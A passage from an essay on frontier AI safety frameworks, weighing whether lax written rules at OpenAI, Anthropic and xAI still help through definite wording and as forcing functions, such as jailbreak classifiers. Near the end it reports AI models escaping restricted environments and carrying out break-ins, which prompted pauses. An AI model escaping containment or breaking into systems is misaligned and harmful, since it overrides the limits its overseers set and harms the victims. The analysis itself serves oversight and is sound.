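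But that rule did not exist. People can write rules only against the foolish acts they foresee, and OpenAI's framework concentrated on release and large-scale internal use, not on the point where the company made its mistake.

Companies also break rules that are easy to keep. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Publishing one would have taken very little effort. The omission is evidence against the idea that companies always do the easy and sensible thing unprompted, but it is equally good evidence that an easy rule may fail to make them do it.

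A low bar helps against drifting standards only if its wording is definite. A company that has grown used to more risk will consider fewer risks "unjustifiable", but it can't reinterpret a numerical limit so easily.

### Something definite to cite

A rule against a plainly foolish act can also help staff resist small concessions. Anthropic would be plainly foolish to remove all its filters against weapons requests, but a rule requiring filters can still help because in practice the pressure comes as a series of modest requests, perhaps from a customer who wants an exemption or a team that wants to change how a filter works. Karnofsky has often seen colleagues respond to such proposals by pointing out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report on the ASL-3 safeguards. He likes this because it discourages changes that add risk but still allows them.

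Staff need some standing to raise the objection. SaferAI found that ten of the twelve companies described fairly well how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model, but seven scored 10 percent or less on having anyone whose role is to challenge management's decisions. Anthropic scored 90 percent for protecting employees who speak up. In Coggins and colleagues' tables, the only thing OpenAI's framework firmly rules out is letting the Safety Advisory Group block the leadership.

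Definite wording also helps outsiders. Critics could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex because they had a sentence to point to, though OpenAI disputed what the sentence meant.

A low bar might also make things worse if people treat whatever it doesn't forbid as approved. Coggins and colleagues think OpenAI's framework encourages the release of models with a medium level of dangerous capability, because the 2025 version dropped that level. They may be reading too much into the omission, since the earlier version allowed those releases too. Still, an employee worried about such a model can now quote less from the document to support their concern.

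### Work that a framework prompts

Karnofsky defends safety frameworks mostly as forcing functions, meaning public goals or requirements that make an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. His main example is protection against jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic's models would not resist jailbreaks on certain weapons topics as well as they do now without something very like the old policy.

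By his account, researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy. Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into live products, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update them whenever those products changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure that partner companies offering Claude ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. They knew from the policy that the company had already decided this work mattered, and the Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated it.

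The formula for added value leaves out this benefit. Suppose a policy leads a company to build safeguards that cut the chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, in the invented units of the earlier table. The safeguards are then worth 10 units, twice as much as the lax rule, even if the policy never blocks a release.

Karnofsky was well placed to see all this, but he also has a stake in its being true, since his 2026 rewrite relies on public goals to produce the same effect. In his favour, he admits he is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it received.

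His claim also has no comparison case, since nobody can observe an Anthropic that never had a policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can't serve as one because they had frameworks too. DeepSeek and Mistral had no full framework and got failing grades from the Future of Life Institute. But companies that care about safety are more likely to write a framework, so comparing the two groups would credit the frameworks with differences that come from the companies' attitudes.

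Anthropic also had ordinary reasons to build the filters. A company whose model helped somebody make a biological weapon would face a scandal and probably lawsuits, and Anthropic found the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards reasonable. Without the policy, it would probably still have built some filters, perhaps later and with more gaps.

The closest thing to a comparison comes from within Anthropic. The company built its strongest filters for the uses its policy singled out, which suggests that the policy guided the work. Karnofsky wonders whether moderate protection across more topics would have been better. But weapons are also among the most dangerous uses, so Anthropic might have started there anyway. The claim that the policy had an effect is believable, mainly because Karnofsky describes how it worked so specifically, but we can't say how much of the protection it produced.

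It is also unclear which feature of the policy created the pressure to take precautions. Karnofsky thinks most of it came from everyone knowing that leadership had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic will invest too little in precautions now that it no longer has to stop without them. He doubts that missing a published goal will be embarrassing enough to replace the threat of having to stop. If he is right, the pressure depended on a strict rule that the company believed might apply.

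On either account, a framework does not act as a forcing function if it requires only what the company already has in place. The ASL-3 requirement prompted work because Anthropic did not yet meet it. A developer that already refuses weapons requests, and promises only to keep refusing them, does not need to build new filters.

According to Mowshowitz's summary of its announcement, Anthropic also credits its policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, after which the idea entered California and New York law. This influence could be a large benefit that the formula leaves out. But Karnofsky says regulation has mostly required companies to have such a policy and has not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

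### What the unrequired pauses imply

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work that their frameworks did not clearly require them to stop. One could conclude that a careful company will stop when it has good reason, so a framework that forbids very little does no harm and stricter rules are unnecessary. Mowshowitz has some sympathy for the view that judgement matters more than promises. He has more hope in a company taking a particular stand now than in its promise to take one later, and he credits Anthropic with standing up to the US Department of War.

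But the clearest examples of pauses that no framework required came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's pauses in July and September followed escapes from restricted environments, and Anthropic's halts followed break-ins by its own models. By contrast, OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before either model had caused a known incident. Its framework had already described the dangers involved in both decisions. These cases are too few to prove anything, and the Hugging Face break-in probably influenced the August decision too. Still, this is what we would expect if people relying on judgement act mainly after accidents and written thresholds help them act earlier.

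How much this matters depends on the threat. A cyber break-in leaves a victim who can complain and evidence engineers can study, so a company may be able to learn from a fairly small one. With biological weapons, the first clear incident might be catastrophic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes this point about irreversible harms in general, contrasting them with the accidents that helped older industries improve their safety practices. A low bar combined with good judgement may therefore be tolerable for some cyber risks but much less so for biology, where a company would have to stop because of a test result alone.
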